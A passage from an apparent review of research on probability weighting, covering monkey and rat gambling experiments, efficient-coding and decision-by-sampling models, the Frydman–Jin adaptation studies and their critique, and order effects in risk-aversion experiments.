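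The simulation could still produce a difference between the two conditions, because the repeated sequences alone can create one. If the certainty equivalents follow an S-shaped curve in the repeated condition and a slightly raised straight line in the mixed condition, the two cross, with the mixed values higher for poor gambles and lower for good ones. They can therefore cross without an inverse S in either condition.

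The small size of the effect is another problem for the one-trial reading. If utility is linear, a change of 0.0036 ml at the extremes corresponds to a Prelec parameter of about 1.04, which is barely distinguishable from no weighting. The separate fits after wins and losses are stronger evidence against this reading. If only the last outcome mattered, every gamble would have gained the same 0.0045 ml after a win and lost the same amount after a loss. The S shape should then have vanished from both sets of trials, but it remained in both.

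As the changes accumulate, they become large enough, and in fact too large. Monkey A did about 38 trials per gamble in an average session. If it took a 90% gamble on 20 of them, the value of that gamble would rise from 0.45 to 0.522 ml, which is more than the gamble can ever deliver. The values of poor gambles fall more slowly, because each loss makes the monkey less likely to take the gamble again, and the rule changes nothing when the monkey takes the sure amount.

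The effect of accumulation in a mixed sequence depends on which outcomes change the value of which gamble. If only a gamble's own outcomes change its value, then 20 plays of the 90% gamble raise its value by the same amount whether they come in a row or scattered among other gambles, and both conditions would show an S. If the last outcome changes the value of whichever gamble comes next, as the article's definitions imply, the values of the mixed gambles all drift together and their certainty equivalents stay on a straight line. So accumulation can explain the S after repetition, and it could also explain why the effect lasted into the triangle trials, where some of the same gambles appeared again, but it doesn't explain the inverse S in mixed sequences.

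A different rule would produce that inverse S. Suppose that the monkey values a gamble as a blend of its expected value and the average R that recent gambles have paid:

V(G) = (1 − k) × expected value + kR.

In a mixed sequence R is about 0.25 ml, if we ignore which gambles the monkey takes, so the blend raises the value of poor gambles and lowers that of good ones. With k = 0.2, the 10% gamble is worth 0.09 ml instead of 0.05, and the 90% gamble 0.41 ml instead of 0.45. In a repeated sequence, R is close to the expected value of the one gamble on offer, so the blend changes nothing on average and produces no S-shape. Explaining the full reversal would require combining the two rules. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues mention a related extension, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, in which each outcome moves the estimated value part of the way towards that outcome, but they left it for later work.

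### Wins and losses in rats and in other monkeys

Experiments with rats give some idea of which updating rules are realistic. In *The Effects of the Previous Outcome on Probabilistic Choice in Rats*, Marshall and Kirkpatrick (2012) trained 24 rats to choose between a certain amount of food (1 or 3 pellets) and an uncertain one (3 or 9 pellets). The probability of the uncertain food was 0.1, 0.33, 0.67 or 0.9 in different phases, so the rats faced something close to a repeated sequence. They chose the uncertain option more often as its probability rose and, according to Marshall's (2013) slides, more often after gains than after losses.

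Marshall and Kirkpatrick's simulations supported a value that decays exponentially and changes with each trial rather than with time. This kind of memory falls between the two interpretations of the monkey model. If the effect of an outcome shrinks by a tenth with every further trial and a monkey keeps taking a 90% gamble, the combined effect of its past outcomes levels off at ten times the one-trial change, or 0.036 ml. With linear utility, a Prelec parameter of 1.5 would give roughly the same distortion. A decaying memory could therefore produce a substantial S-shape in repeated sequences without raising the gamble's value above its prize. In mixed sequences, it would still shift all gambles alike.

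Another rat experiment is closer to the monkeys' mixed condition. In *Lateral orbitofrontal cortex promotes trial-by-trial learning of risky, but not spatial, biases*, Constantinople, Piet and colleagues (2019) trained 36 rats to choose between a sure and a risky portion of water. The rate of clicks from a loudspeaker indicated how much water was available on each side, and the number of light flashes indicated the probability of getting it. The offers changed from trial to trial, the risky side switched at random, and each outcome was independent of the last.

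After winning a risky choice, the rats were more likely to choose the risky side again, although this gained them nothing. Losing one did not change their willingness to gamble. They also gambled more after an improbable win than after a probable one. The monkey model likewise makes gambling more attractive after a win, but it makes gambling less attractive by the same amount after a loss, and the size of the change does not depend on how improbable the win was.

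The S shape from repetition depends on adjustments that do not shrink as wins become more expected, but the rats' adjustments did shrink. A learner that reacts to surprise adjusts upward in proportion to 1 − p after a win and downward in proportion to p after a loss, where p is the probability of winning. Over many plays of one gamble, the average upward and downward changes are both proportional to p(1 − p), so they cancel. If the learner reacts only to wins, as the rats did, only the upward change remains, and it is the same for a 10% gamble as for a 90% one. Neither pattern lowers poor gambles while raising good ones, as the S shape requires.

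Constantinople and colleagues also showed that the reaction to a win depends on brain activity around the time of the outcome. In 13 rats, they used light to silence the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, for four seconds from the moment the rat moved to report its choice. On the next trial, the rats no longer favoured the risky side after a risky win. Silencing the region while the rats watched the flashes and listened to the clicks did not remove this bias, and neither did the laser alone in three control rats. The bias is therefore unlikely to come from slow changes in the rats' appetite for risk, which would make wins and further gambling coincide without one causing the other.

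A single learning process can produce both curved probability weighting and effects of earlier outcomes on later choices. *An Analysis of Decision Under Risk in Rats* (Constantinople, Piet and Brody, 2019) found that rats show many of the biases that prospect theory describes in people, and that earlier trials affected their choices. A learning model reproduced both findings by updating the value of an action after each outcome, using the outcome's subjective value according to prospect theory. Because prospect theory is built into the model, its success doesn't show that a history of wins and losses can by itself make a straight weighting function curved.

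The strength of the reaction may not be constant either. *Uncertainty and reward histories have distinct effects on decisions after wins and losses*, a 2025 preprint on rats in a task where the better option changed over time, reports that recent rewards and recent unpredictability both altered the animals' sensitivity to wins and losses. It measures unpredictability as the average size of the gap between expected and received reward, ignoring the gap's direction. In a repeated block with a 90% gamble, this gap is usually small, whereas with a 50% gamble it is large on every play. A single η for all gambles and both conditions might therefore be too simple, although the rats, unlike the monkeys, had a reason to learn from each outcome because their task kept changing.

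Research on monkeys and people suggests that probability weighting itself changes from one decision to the next. In *Dynamic prospect theory*, Tymula, Wang and colleagues (2023) added trial-by-trial learning from prediction errors, the gaps between expected and received reward, to a standard prospect theory model. They fitted it to a large set of gambling choices by monkeys and to people's choices in the same task, found similar results in both, and concluded that prospect theory is wrong to treat probability weighting as static. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues had instead found that the last outcome affected utility. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a one-parameter Prelec curve cannot raise all weights together, so a general rise in optimism appears as a change in the fitted utility exponent.

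### Learning from feedback over many choices

Feedback can also change probability weighting over a whole session. In one laboratory experiment, 62 people made a series of similar risky choices, but only some saw the result immediately after each choice. The weighting function moved significantly towards a straight line in that group but not in the group without immediate results, so practice at choosing was not enough to produce the change. This fits the discovered preference hypothesis, the idea that people find out what they want through repetition and feedback.

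Feedback affects how people weight probabilities even when they know the exact odds. In *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*, Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer used a repeated gambling task in which the probabilities were fully described. People who saw the outcome of each trial gave small probabilities less weight than people who did not. Comparing models for each person separately suggested that feedback moved the weights towards the stated probabilities. The weights were lower relative to the group without feedback, so participants who received feedback did not necessarily give a 10% chance a weight below 0.10.

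If monkeys learn as humans do, long experience should bring both of their weighting curves close to a straight line. In the 2019 data, the two curves lay on opposite sides of that line even after thousands of training trials. So even if the mixed sessions came first, learning could explain the reversal only if it moved the curve past the straight line, and neither human experiment shows this.

### Choices from description and from experience

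The best-known effect of feedback on probability weighting is the description–experience gap. In a choice from description, the experimenter states the possible outcomes and their probabilities, while in a choice from experience, people learn them from outcomes they observe. In some experiments they choose repeatedly and see what they get, and sometimes also what the other option would have given them. In the most studied version, the sampling task, they draw as many trial outcomes as they like without consequences and then make a single choice that counts. Many researchers concluded from experiments by Barron and Erev in 2003 and by Hertwig and colleagues in 2004 that experience reverses the inverse S, so that people underweight rare outcomes instead of overweighting them.

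Much of the original gap came from sampling error. Someone who draws five times from an option with a 10% chance of winning has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing a win. If they ignore the prize, they may not know it exists. Aydogan and Gao (2016), in *Are Black Swans Really Ignored?*, review later experiments in which people had to draw large or representative samples. The gap became smaller in some studies but did not generally disappear, so sampling error explains only part of it.

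Averaging over people can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose, as in an example by Aydogan and Gao, that everyone has the same inverse-S curve and draws five times from the 10% option. Half see no win and half see one, so they act on experienced probabilities of 0% and 20%. On the Prelec curve with *a* = 0.6, these probabilities have weights of 0 and 0.26, which average 0.13, whereas people who read a description of the 10% chance would give it a weight of 0.19. An experimenter who looks only at the group would conclude that experience lowers the weight of a 10% chance, even though nobody's curve has changed. On a curve that crosses the diagonal between 10% and 20%, the average would fall below 0.10 and look like outright underweighting.

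Consistent with this, in 2008 Rakow and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap by giving each person in the description group the same information a matched person had gathered by sampling. Early studies also tended to infer underweighting from a preference for, say, a sure $1 over a 10% chance of $10, but a person with concave utility and no probability weighting would make the same choice.

Aydogan and Gao designed an experiment to remove these problems at once. Their subjects drew every outcome from a finite set without putting any back, so the frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities exactly and everyone had the same information. As in the midweight method, the experimenters first found amounts of money equally spaced in utility and then used them to measure the weights. Experience weakened the inverse S but did not turn it into an S. Subjects still overweighted small probabilities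 and underweighted large ones, but less than they did with descriptions.

Other studies disagree about the direction. Among those that Aydogan and Gao review, some found that people underweight small probabilities after sampling, some found linear weighting or a weaker inverse S, and some found a stronger inverse S. These studies differ in how they handled sampling error and in how much people were told about the possible outcomes. The second difference matters because people who have only sampled may doubt that they have seen every possible outcome. Aydogan (2017), in *Decisions from Experience and from Description*, therefore divides the gap into the beliefs people form about the probabilities and the weight they give to the probabilities they believe in.

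### Why the monkeys' reversal is a different effect

The monkeys could use both the bars and the outcomes in the mixed and repeated sequences, so the two conditions cannot be treated as choices from description and choices from experience, respectively. The review *The description–experience gap* points out that experimenters cannot give monkeys a pure description because monkeys have no language. Monkeys learn what the symbols mean from outcomes, and further outcomes maintain that knowledge, so all such tasks combine description with experience.

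The effects also differ in size. In Aydogan and Gao's experiment, which is the cleanest of these comparisons for measuring weights, experience straightened the probability weighting curve. In the monkeys, repetition pushed the curve past straight and made it S-shaped. If the same mechanism is responsible, it must be considerably stronger in monkeys, or stronger when the experience consists of real rewards rather than free samples.

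Sampling error may link the two effects. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues argue that it should have affected both conditions equally, because measuring a gamble took about the same number of trials in each. But the order of the outcomes may matter more than their total number. In a repeated block, a monkey sees the results of a single gamble one after another and could come to rely on them instead of the width of the bar. In a mixed sequence, those results are interspersed with the results of other gambles, which makes them harder to use.

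Lucky and unlucky runs would cancel out over many blocks if the monkey kept sampling regardless, but not if it avoided a gamble after a few early losses and so never discovered that it had been unlucky. Aydogan and Gao mention this as the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself once and never sat on a stove again, hot or cold. The effect could explain why repetition lowered the monkeys' certainty equivalents for poor gambles, but not why repetition raised them for good gambles, since the effect would lower those too.

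## Effects of the probabilities seen earlier

The probabilities a chooser has seen recently may change how it weighs the next one, even if it never learns the outcome of any gamble. Someone who has just priced thirty gambles with chances between 40% and 60% might notice the step from 50% to 55% more readily than someone who has been pricing long shots and near-certainties. This would be adaptation, a change in sensitivity caused by the range or frequency of recently seen values. It could have affected the monkeys because a repeated sequence showed them one probability for dozens of trials, while a mixed sequence showed them all nine.

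### Efficient coding

Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, derive decision weights from efficient coding, the principle from neuroscience that the brain represents most precisely the values it expects to encounter most often. In their model, a person values a gamble in proportion to its perceived probability of paying out, but this perception is noisy even when the person sees the exact number.

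The chooser starts with a prior belief, a distribution over the probabilities it expects to see. Let F(p) be the share of that distribution at or below p. When a gamble with probability p appears, each of n independent units switches on with probability

θ(p) = sin²(πF(p)/2).

The chooser's only information about p is R, the number of units that switch on. Frydman and Jin call the units neurons but do not mean brain cells. They take the rule from Heng, Woodford and Polanía, who derived it by maximising the mutual information between p and R, or how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about p. θ depends on p only through F, so it rises fastest where the prior is densest.

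Suppose a chooser has ten units and half of its prior is spread evenly over the whole probability scale. If the other half lies between 38% and 62%, a 45% chance switches on an average of 3.0 units and a 55% chance switches on 7.0. If the other half lies near the ends of the scale, at 10–21% and 79–90%, the averages are 4.6 and 5.4. The number of units switched on varies by about 1.5 from one showing to the next, so the chooser can usually tell the two probabilities apart with the first prior but usually can't with the second.

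Finally, the chooser combines R with its prior by Bayes' rule and takes the mean of the resulting distribution as its estimate of p. The decision weight is the average of that estimate over all the counts that p might produce. In this example, which uses the settings from Frydman and Jin's illustration, increasing p from 45% to 55% raises the decision weight from about 0.44 to 0.56 for the first chooser and from about 0.46 to 0.54 for the second.

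The shape of the weighting curve therefore depends on the prior. In an April 2023 draft, Frydman and Jin show that a prior with more mass on extreme probabilities than on intermediate ones produces the familiar inverse S. If the prior is concentrated on intermediate probabilities, the curve is steep there, as in S-shaped weighting.

The prediction also depends on what the code is assumed to optimise. When Frydman and Jin had the units maximise expected earnings instead of information, the two priors in the example produced similar curves. A person who adapts to maximise earnings would show little of the effect.

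### Decision by sampling

Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed a simpler mechanism in 2006, called decision by sampling. A person who sees a probability compares it with some earlier ones drawn from memory. In the most basic version, the probability's decision weight is its relative rank, meaning the share of remembered probabilities that it exceeds. If someone remembers chances of 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90%, a 15% chance exceeds six of the ten and has a weight of 0.6. The same chance has a weight of 0 for someone who remembers only chances between 40% and 60%.

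The rank of a probability rises quickly where many remembered values lie, so this mechanism also makes people most sensitive to the values they have met most often. Bhui and Gershman argued in 2018 that decision by sampling can implement efficient coding, and Frydman and Jin treat their own results as evidence for both. The two mechanisms make different predictions when someone sees the same probability repeatedly, as the monkeys did.

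### An experiment with different earlier gambles

Frydman and Jin recruited 750 people online. On each trial, subjects saw a gamble that paid $25 with probability p and nothing otherwise, and moved a slider to the sure amount they considered equally good. The first thirty trials were adaptation trials, whose probabilities depended on the subject's group, and the next six were test trials.

Each subject's test probabilities came from one of three ranges: low (11–31%), middle (38–62%) or high (69–89%). For each range, two groups priced the same six gambles, but one had seen mid-range probabilities in the adaptation trials and the other had seen different ones. The computer settled at most one trial per person, and only for a randomly chosen tenth of the subjects, so earlier wins and losses could not have caused the differences between groups.

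After exclusions, 532 subjects remained. Frydman and Jin divided each certainty equivalent by $25, which gives the decision weight if utility is linear. They then fitted a straight line to each group's test trials. The last two columns of the table show the height of each line at the two ends of the test range.

| Test range | Probabilities in adaptation trials | Slope | Weight at lower end | Weight at upper end |
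|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–31% | Low | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 11–31% | Middle | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 38–62% | Low and high | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 38–62% | Middle | 1.21 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 69–89% | High | 1.01 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 69–89% | Middle | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

In all three ranges, the slope was steeper for people who had already seen probabilities from that range. The difference was clearly significant for low and middle probabilities but was not significant for high ones (p = 0.16). An earlier experiment by the same authors, with 600 other subjects and 24 adaptation trials, gave similar slopes. In that experiment, the difference for high probabilities was significant at the 5% level.

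The groups also differ in the height of their lines. A 31% chance had a weight of 0.21 after low probabilities but only 0.13 after middling ones, and a 69% chance had a higher weight after middling probabilities than after high ones. People seem to have judged a gamble partly by contrast with those they had just priced, as we would expect under a rank rule. Frydman and Jin tested the slopes rather than the heights, so the differences in height are less certain.

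Every weight in the table is below the stated probability, but the weights were calculated assuming linear utility. If utility is a power function with an exponent of 0.7, a weight of 0.09 becomes about 0.19, which means these people overweight an 11% chance. Frydman and Jin repeated the analysis with exponents of 0.7 and 0.88, and the slope differences for low and middle probabilities remained significant. The evidence that earlier gambles change sensitivity to probability is therefore much firmer than any conclusion about whether people overweight or underweight a particular chance.

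Frydman and Jin excluded 83 people whose prices fell as the chance of winning rose during the adaptation trials, and another 135 who failed an attention check. The check was a final gamble with a probability far from any the subject had seen, and people failed if they answered it faster than the trial before. This rule could have removed people who had not formed an expectation about the probabilities, in whom adaptation should be weakest. However, Frydman and Jin had registered the rule in advance, and their main results held without it. When they based the exclusions on the test trials instead, the effects were stronger and significant in all three ranges.

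### Beliefs about the next gamble

Frydman and Jin also measured the prior belief directly. Before the first trial and again after the fifteenth, subjects divided 100% among ten bins to show where they expected the next gamble's probability of winning to fall. At the start, the average answers did not differ between groups and put the most weight on the middle of the scale. After fifteen trials they differed clearly, and each group's answers resembled the probabilities that group had seen.

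These beliefs predicted prices fifteen or more trials later. For every additional ten percentage points of probability that a subject had assigned to the low range, the slope in that range was about 0.04 steeper. The relation had the same sign in the other two ranges but was significant only at the 10% level. Frydman and Jin also put each subject's stated beliefs into the efficient coding model, and its output helped to predict prices even after they controlled for the true probability.

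This analysis pools people from different adaptation groups. Since the adaptation trials changed both beliefs and prices, the two would be correlated even if the beliefs had no influence on the prices. A correlation within each group would be stronger evidence that the beliefs influence the prices.

The latest version of the article is a working paper from April 2025, which Frydman lists on his website as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

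### Learning the range or reacting to the last trial

The strongest criticism of this line of research concerns an earlier experiment on payoffs, which Frydman and Jin published in 2022 as *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*. In it, 150 people made 600 choices each between a sure amount and a 50% chance of a larger one. The amounts varied widely in one half of the session, with prizes from $8 to $32, and narrowly in the other, with prizes from $16 to $24. Thirty pairs of options appeared in both halves. According to a 2020 draft of the article, raising the sure amount by $1 made people 18.6 percentage points more likely to take it in the narrow condition and 13.7 points more likely in the wide one.

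Hertel, Igan and Smith (2023), in *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)*, argue that such a difference does not show that people learned the range. They imagine Bob, who guesses a random number on every trial and sees the right answer afterwards. Bob always guesses the previous answer. His thousandth guess is no better than his second, but the average of his guesses will approach the average of the numbers, so a researcher who looked only at averages might conclude that he had learned the distribution. To show that someone has learned, a researcher has to show that their behaviour changes over the trials.

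They looked for such a change in the published data and did not find one. In 124 regressions, they estimated how sensitivity to the two amounts changed over the trials. Of the 248 estimates, 44 were significant at the 5% level, all in the opposite direction to the one learning would produce.

This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The regressions overlap heavily because they all use the same data, with different subsets and formulas. If people adapted within the first fifteen or twenty trials, they would also have shown little further change over the remaining hundreds. Tiredness could also make choices less sensitive to the amounts as the session went on, hiding any growth. Comparing how the gap between the two conditions changed over time would have removed a general effect of tiredness, but Hertel and colleagues analysed each condition separately because they found the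 combined analysis hard to interpret.

Their other test is more damaging. They calculated how far the amounts on each trial were from those on the previous trial. People were less sensitive to the current amounts after a big jump, and big jumps are more common when the amounts vary widely. When they added this distance to the regression, the difference between the wide and narrow conditions was no longer significant at the 5% level. On the thirty common pairs, the estimates for both amounts fell by about half. The distance and the condition are related by design, so their separate effects are hard to estimate, and half of the effect may well remain. Still, a reaction to the previous trial accounts for a good part of what had looked like adaptation to a range.

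Hertel and colleagues also cast doubt on the second experiment in the 2022 article, in which 200 people saw mostly large prizes in one half of the session and mostly small ones in the other. Efficient coding implies that people who see mostly large prizes are more sensitive to differences among them, but Hertel and colleagues found them less sensitive. They reproduced the main published result, that people gambled more when large prizes were common, but not when they used only data from the first half of the session.

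Frydman's list of papers includes no reply to this critique, but it does include a new experiment on payoffs. In *Adaptation Through Experience or Description*, Frydman and Jin randomised whether participants received information about the distribution of amounts. This design can separate the two explanations, because a description changes what people expect without changing the trial they have just done.

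The objection applies less strongly to the experiment on probabilities. Only the first of the six test trials came directly after an adaptation trial; the other five followed test trials, and both groups had the same set of test trials. If people reacted only to the previous trial, the difference between the groups would have to come almost entirely from one trial in six. A reaction that lasted for several trials could still explain the difference, and Frydman and Jin chose a short test because they expected the effect of the adaptation trials to fade. They report the six trials together, so it isn't clear how quickly the effect faded.

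The stated beliefs don't fully answer the objection either. If each participant put all 100% on the bin containing the last probability they saw, the group's average answer would still appear to reflect the whole distribution accurately.

The dispute is about how earlier gambles affect measured probability weighting, not whether they do. If Hertel and colleagues are right, earlier gambles change people's choices for only a trial or two, and the effect doesn't come from an expectation that people build up and keep.

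### A stable code with a changing prior

The direction of adaptation is also in dispute. In Frydman and Jin's model, seeing certain probabilities often changes both the prior and the precision of the code. Tong and colleagues let the two vary separately. In their account, people encode probabilities near 0 and 1 most precisely and those in the middle least, whatever they have seen recently, while the prior follows recent experience. For a code based on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), with a small amount of noise σ, the average error in the perceived probability is approximately

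σ²p²(1 − p)² × (slope of the log of the prior at p) + 2σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

The first term pulls the estimate towards probabilities the person expects. With a flat prior, this term is zero, and the second term alone pushes small probabilities up and large ones down, producing an inverse-S curve. For σ = 0.5, the second term changes 10% to about 13.6% and 90% to about 86.4%.

Tong and colleagues tested whether people's estimates move towards frequent values or away from them. They showed 26 people arrays of dots in two colours and asked for the proportion of one colour. Most of the true proportions lay around two values equally far from 50%. The estimates moved towards these two values. If people's encoding had fully matched this distribution, they would have encoded the two values more precisely than nearby ones, which would have pushed the estimates away.

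This conflicts with the experiment on $25 gambles. If estimates move towards a common value, those just below it rise and those just above it fall, so the curve becomes flatter around that value. Frydman and Jin found that it became steeper. They show that two earlier models with a fixed code, one by Khaw, Li and Woodford and the other by Enke and Graeber, predict the flattening, and they count their results as evidence against both models.

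The tasks may explain part of the conflict. Estimating the proportion of dots in an array is difficult, so it makes sense to rely on which proportions are common. Frydman and Jin's subjects could read the percentage on the screen and had to decide what it was worth to them, which leaves more room for comparisons with earlier gambles. Tong and colleagues suggest that the prior and the code might adapt at different speeds, but this doesn't easily reconcile the results, because if the code adapts more slowly, thirty trials should mainly have changed the prior and flattened the curve.

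For choices between gambles, Tong and colleagues rely on data from other experiments that did not deliberately vary the range of probabilities. In 187,150 choices by 153 people, a code with high precision near 0 and 1 fitted clearly better than one with equal precision everywhere. In prices set by 75 people, it fitted only slightly better. These data support their explanation of the usual inverse S, but the evidence that the prior follows recent experience comes from the dot task.

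### When only the fitted curve changes

A weighting curve can appear to change with the set of gambles even if the chooser doesn't adapt. For example, a person with linear utility and true decision weights w(p) = p^0.7 overweights every probability, giving a 10% chance a weight of 0.20 and a 90% chance a weight of 0.93. The one-parameter Prelec curve cannot take this form, so its fitted shape depends on the gamble used. It is an inverse S (*a* = 0.57) when fitted to the 10% gamble alone and an S (*a* = 1.16) when fitted to the 90% gamble alone.

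An experimenter who tested one group mostly with long shots and another mostly with near-certainties could find opposite shapes of probability weighting even if the groups had identical preferences. Decision by sampling predicts that the two groups would actually come to weigh probabilities differently. The experimenter could not tell from the fitted curves alone which had happened, because the formula is fitted to different gambles in each group.

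Frydman and Jin avoid this problem by comparing the groups only on gambles that both groups priced. The monkey experiment largely avoids it too, because both kinds of sequence drew on the same nine gambles, although not every session covered all nine. A formula with the wrong shape would distort the monkeys' curves for both kinds of sequence in a similar way, so it could not easily make them differ.

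### Adaptation to a single repeated probability

In a mixed sequence, a monkey that adapts quickly should come to expect all nine probabilities about equally. With ten units and an even prior, the efficient coding model gives a 10% chance a weight of about 0.14 and a 90% chance a weight of about 0.86. This weak inverse S arises because the scale has limits, so an estimate of a very small probability has more room to be too high than too low.

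In a repeated sequence, the same monkey should come to expect the probability it keeps seeing. Suppose half of its prior is still spread evenly and the other half lies within two percentage points of the current gamble. The weight of a repeated 10% chance is then about 0.10, and that of a repeated 90% chance about 0.90. The monkey perceives each probability almost correctly on average because it already expects it. The nine results form a nearly straight line when connected.

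Efficient coding can therefore explain why the certainty equivalents crossed, but not why repetition changed both monkeys' probability weighting past linear to an S shape. The account of Tong and colleagues has the same limitation, because a very strong expectation makes the monkey's estimate settle on the repeated probability, which gives linear weighting, and a weaker one leaves some of the usual inverse S.

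The steeper slopes in Frydman and Jin's experiment do not explain the S, because they measured something different. Their subjects adapted to a range and then priced several gambles within it. The monkeys saw only one gamble during a repeated block, so the block could not reveal greater sensitivity to differences around that gamble's probability. The curve for the repeated condition also joins nine points measured after nine different kinds of adaptation, so its slope does not describe how well a monkey could tell neighbouring probabilities apart at any one time. Adaptation could produce an S in this way only if the monkeys expected middling probabilities during the repeated blocks, and nothing in the task would have led them to. In the model, even a prior concentrated between 38% and 62% gives a 10% chance too much weight, about 0.21.

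Decision by sampling does worse. Suppose that half of a monkey's remembered probabilities are spread evenly over the scale, half are copies of the gamble it keeps seeing, and a tie counts as half a win. A repeated 10% chance then has a weight of 0.30 and a repeated 90% chance a weight of 0.70. In a mixed sequence, the corresponding weights are 0.08 and 0.92. The theory therefore predicts that repetition produces the inverse S, the opposite of what happened. If ties are left out of the count, the repeated curve is straight and the mixed one slightly S-shaped, so the predicted difference is still in the wrong direction.

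Adaptation can explain a difference between the conditions only if it happened within a block. Over many sessions, both conditions showed the monkeys much the same probabilities, so an animal that adapted over days would have had much the same prior in each. Frydman and Jin's subjects changed their expectations within fifteen trials, and the monkeys' repeated blocks were typically longer than that, so the monkeys would have had time to adapt within a block if they resemble people in this respect.

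Other experiments with monkeys are a problem for this explanation, even when the sequences were mixed. Farashahi and colleagues found S-shaped weighting for juice when the gambles varied randomly over the whole range of probabilities. An even prior over that range should produce a weak inverse S instead.

Adaptation and reactions to earlier outcomes could each have contributed to different parts of the monkeys' reversal. Expecting a wide range of probabilities would pull the weights for mixed gambles towards the middle, and accumulated wins and losses could produce the S-shaped weighting after repetition. Frydman and Jin's procedure removes the influence of earlier outcomes by withholding them. This is hard to do with monkeys, because the juice they win from the gambles is also what keeps them working.

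## Experimental designs that detect order effects

If people react to outcomes, learn or adapt, the order of trials should matter, but an experiment can show this only if the order varies independently of everything else. Economists usually call a sequence effect an order effect. One well-known dispute is over whether people become more cautious because the stakes have risen or because they have already answered the same questions for smaller amounts.

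### Higher stakes or later questions

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave students and business school staff a menu of ten choices between two options. Option A paid $2.00 or $1.60, and option B paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger amount was the same for both options and rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who maximizes expected value chooses the safer option A in the first four rows and then switches to B. A higher number of safe choices indicates more risk aversion, but it doesn't separate the effects of utility and probability weighting.

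Everyone began with this menu. Most people then repeated it with hypothetical amounts 20, 50 or 90 times as large, then with real payments of that size, and finally with the original amounts again. They had to give up their winnings from the first menu to play for high stakes, and all agreed. With real payments, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 to 6.0 at 20 times the original amounts, 6.8 at 50 times and 7.2 at 90 times. Raising hypothetical amounts made almost no difference.

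Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, objected that the high real stakes in Holt and Laury's experiment always came after the low ones. Having people give up their earlier winnings removes the effect on wealth, but they have still done the menu before. Holt and Laury had partly addressed this by repeating the original stakes at the end. People then made about as many safe choices as at the start (5.3 against 5.2 in the 20-times sessions). Harrison and colleagues replied that people might simply have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent. The return to low stakes also cannot rule out a contrast effect, in which $40 seems more worth protecting to someone who has just been playing for $2.

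The increase from 20 to 90 times is harder to attribute to order, because different people faced these stakes at the same point in the session. But only 19 people played for 50 times the original amounts and 18 for 90 times, and Harrison and colleagues note that an order effect could grow with the stakes.

They tested the objection on 178 students. One group completed the original menu and then a menu with ten times the amounts, while another completed only the larger one. Assuming a power utility function, they estimated a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone who chooses by expected value. It was 0.37 for the small amounts and 0.74 for the large amounts that followed them, but 0.57 for people who saw the large amounts alone. A little over half of the apparent effect of stakes was therefore real, and the rest came from order.

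Holt and Laury answered in 2005, in an article also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, with new data from 216 students. Some completed both menus in the original order, while others completed a single menu with low or high stakes, either real or hypothetical. The table gives the average number of safe choices in the three studies.

| Study | Arrangement | Original amounts | Larger amounts |
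|---|---|---|---|
| Holt and Laury, 2002 | Original, later 20 times | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Harrison and colleagues | Original, then 10 times | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Harrison and colleagues | 10 times only | | 6.0 |
| Holt and Laury, 2005 | Original, then 20 times | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Holt and Laury, 2005 | Separate groups, real | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Holt and Laury, 2005 | Separate groups, hypothetical | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Higher real stakes led people to make one more safe choice, whether or not they had done the lower-stakes menu first. When separate groups faced each stake level, the effect of real stakes was significant, but the effect of hypothetical stakes was not. *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently* also finds that higher stakes increase risk aversion on this menu and reports that this result is robust to order effects.

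The size of the order effect is less clear. At 20 times the original amounts, people who had already done a menu made 0.4 more safe choices than people who had not (7.1 against 6.7), and one of two tests found this marginally significant (p = 0.09). But the people who did both menus had also made 0.4 more safe choices on the original amounts than a third group that did only that menu (6.1 against 5.7). Neither group had done a menu before this one, so this gap cannot be an order effect, and a chance difference between groups could equally explain the gap at high stakes. Harrison and colleagues had no group that did only the low-stakes menu, so they could not make this check and adjusted for demographic differences instead.

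When separate groups each take part in only one condition, nobody carries anything over from another condition. The main weakness of this design is that any difference between the groups could come from the people in them, including differences in how carefully they choose. Large groups reduce this problem, but the design isn't practical for a laboratory with two monkeys.

### Why counterbalancing does not remove carryover

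In a crossover design, each subject goes through both conditions, so researchers don't have to compare different people. If everyone does condition A before condition B, practice, fatigue or drift could produce any difference between the two. Counterbalancing, in which half of the subjects do A first and half do B first, cancels changes that depend only on the passage of time, but not carryover from the first condition to the second.

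Suppose that condition A raises a measured parameter by 0.2, condition B lowers it by 0.2, and half of the first condition's effect persists into the second. The true difference between the conditions is 0.4.

| Order | Measured in A | Measured in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.2 | −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1 | 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Both orders give 0.3, and so does their average, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that order didn't matter. Comparing only the first blocks gives the correct answer, 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4, and comparing only the second blocks gives 0.2. The gap between these two comparisons reveals the carryover. More generally, if a share *c* of the first effect persists, a counterbalanced experiment measures the true difference multiplied by 1 − c/2. If people instead react against the earlier condition, *c* is negative and the experiment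 exaggerates the difference.

Analysing only first blocks makes the estimate less precise, because it discards half of the data and compares different people again. Suppose that the parameter varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5 and each measurement adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 40 people, the standard error is about 0.045 for the counterbalanced estimate and 0.17 for the first-block estimate. The counterbalanced estimate of 0.3 is biased, but it will usually be closer to the truth than the unbiased first-block estimate. With more than about 110 people this reverses, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from carryover.

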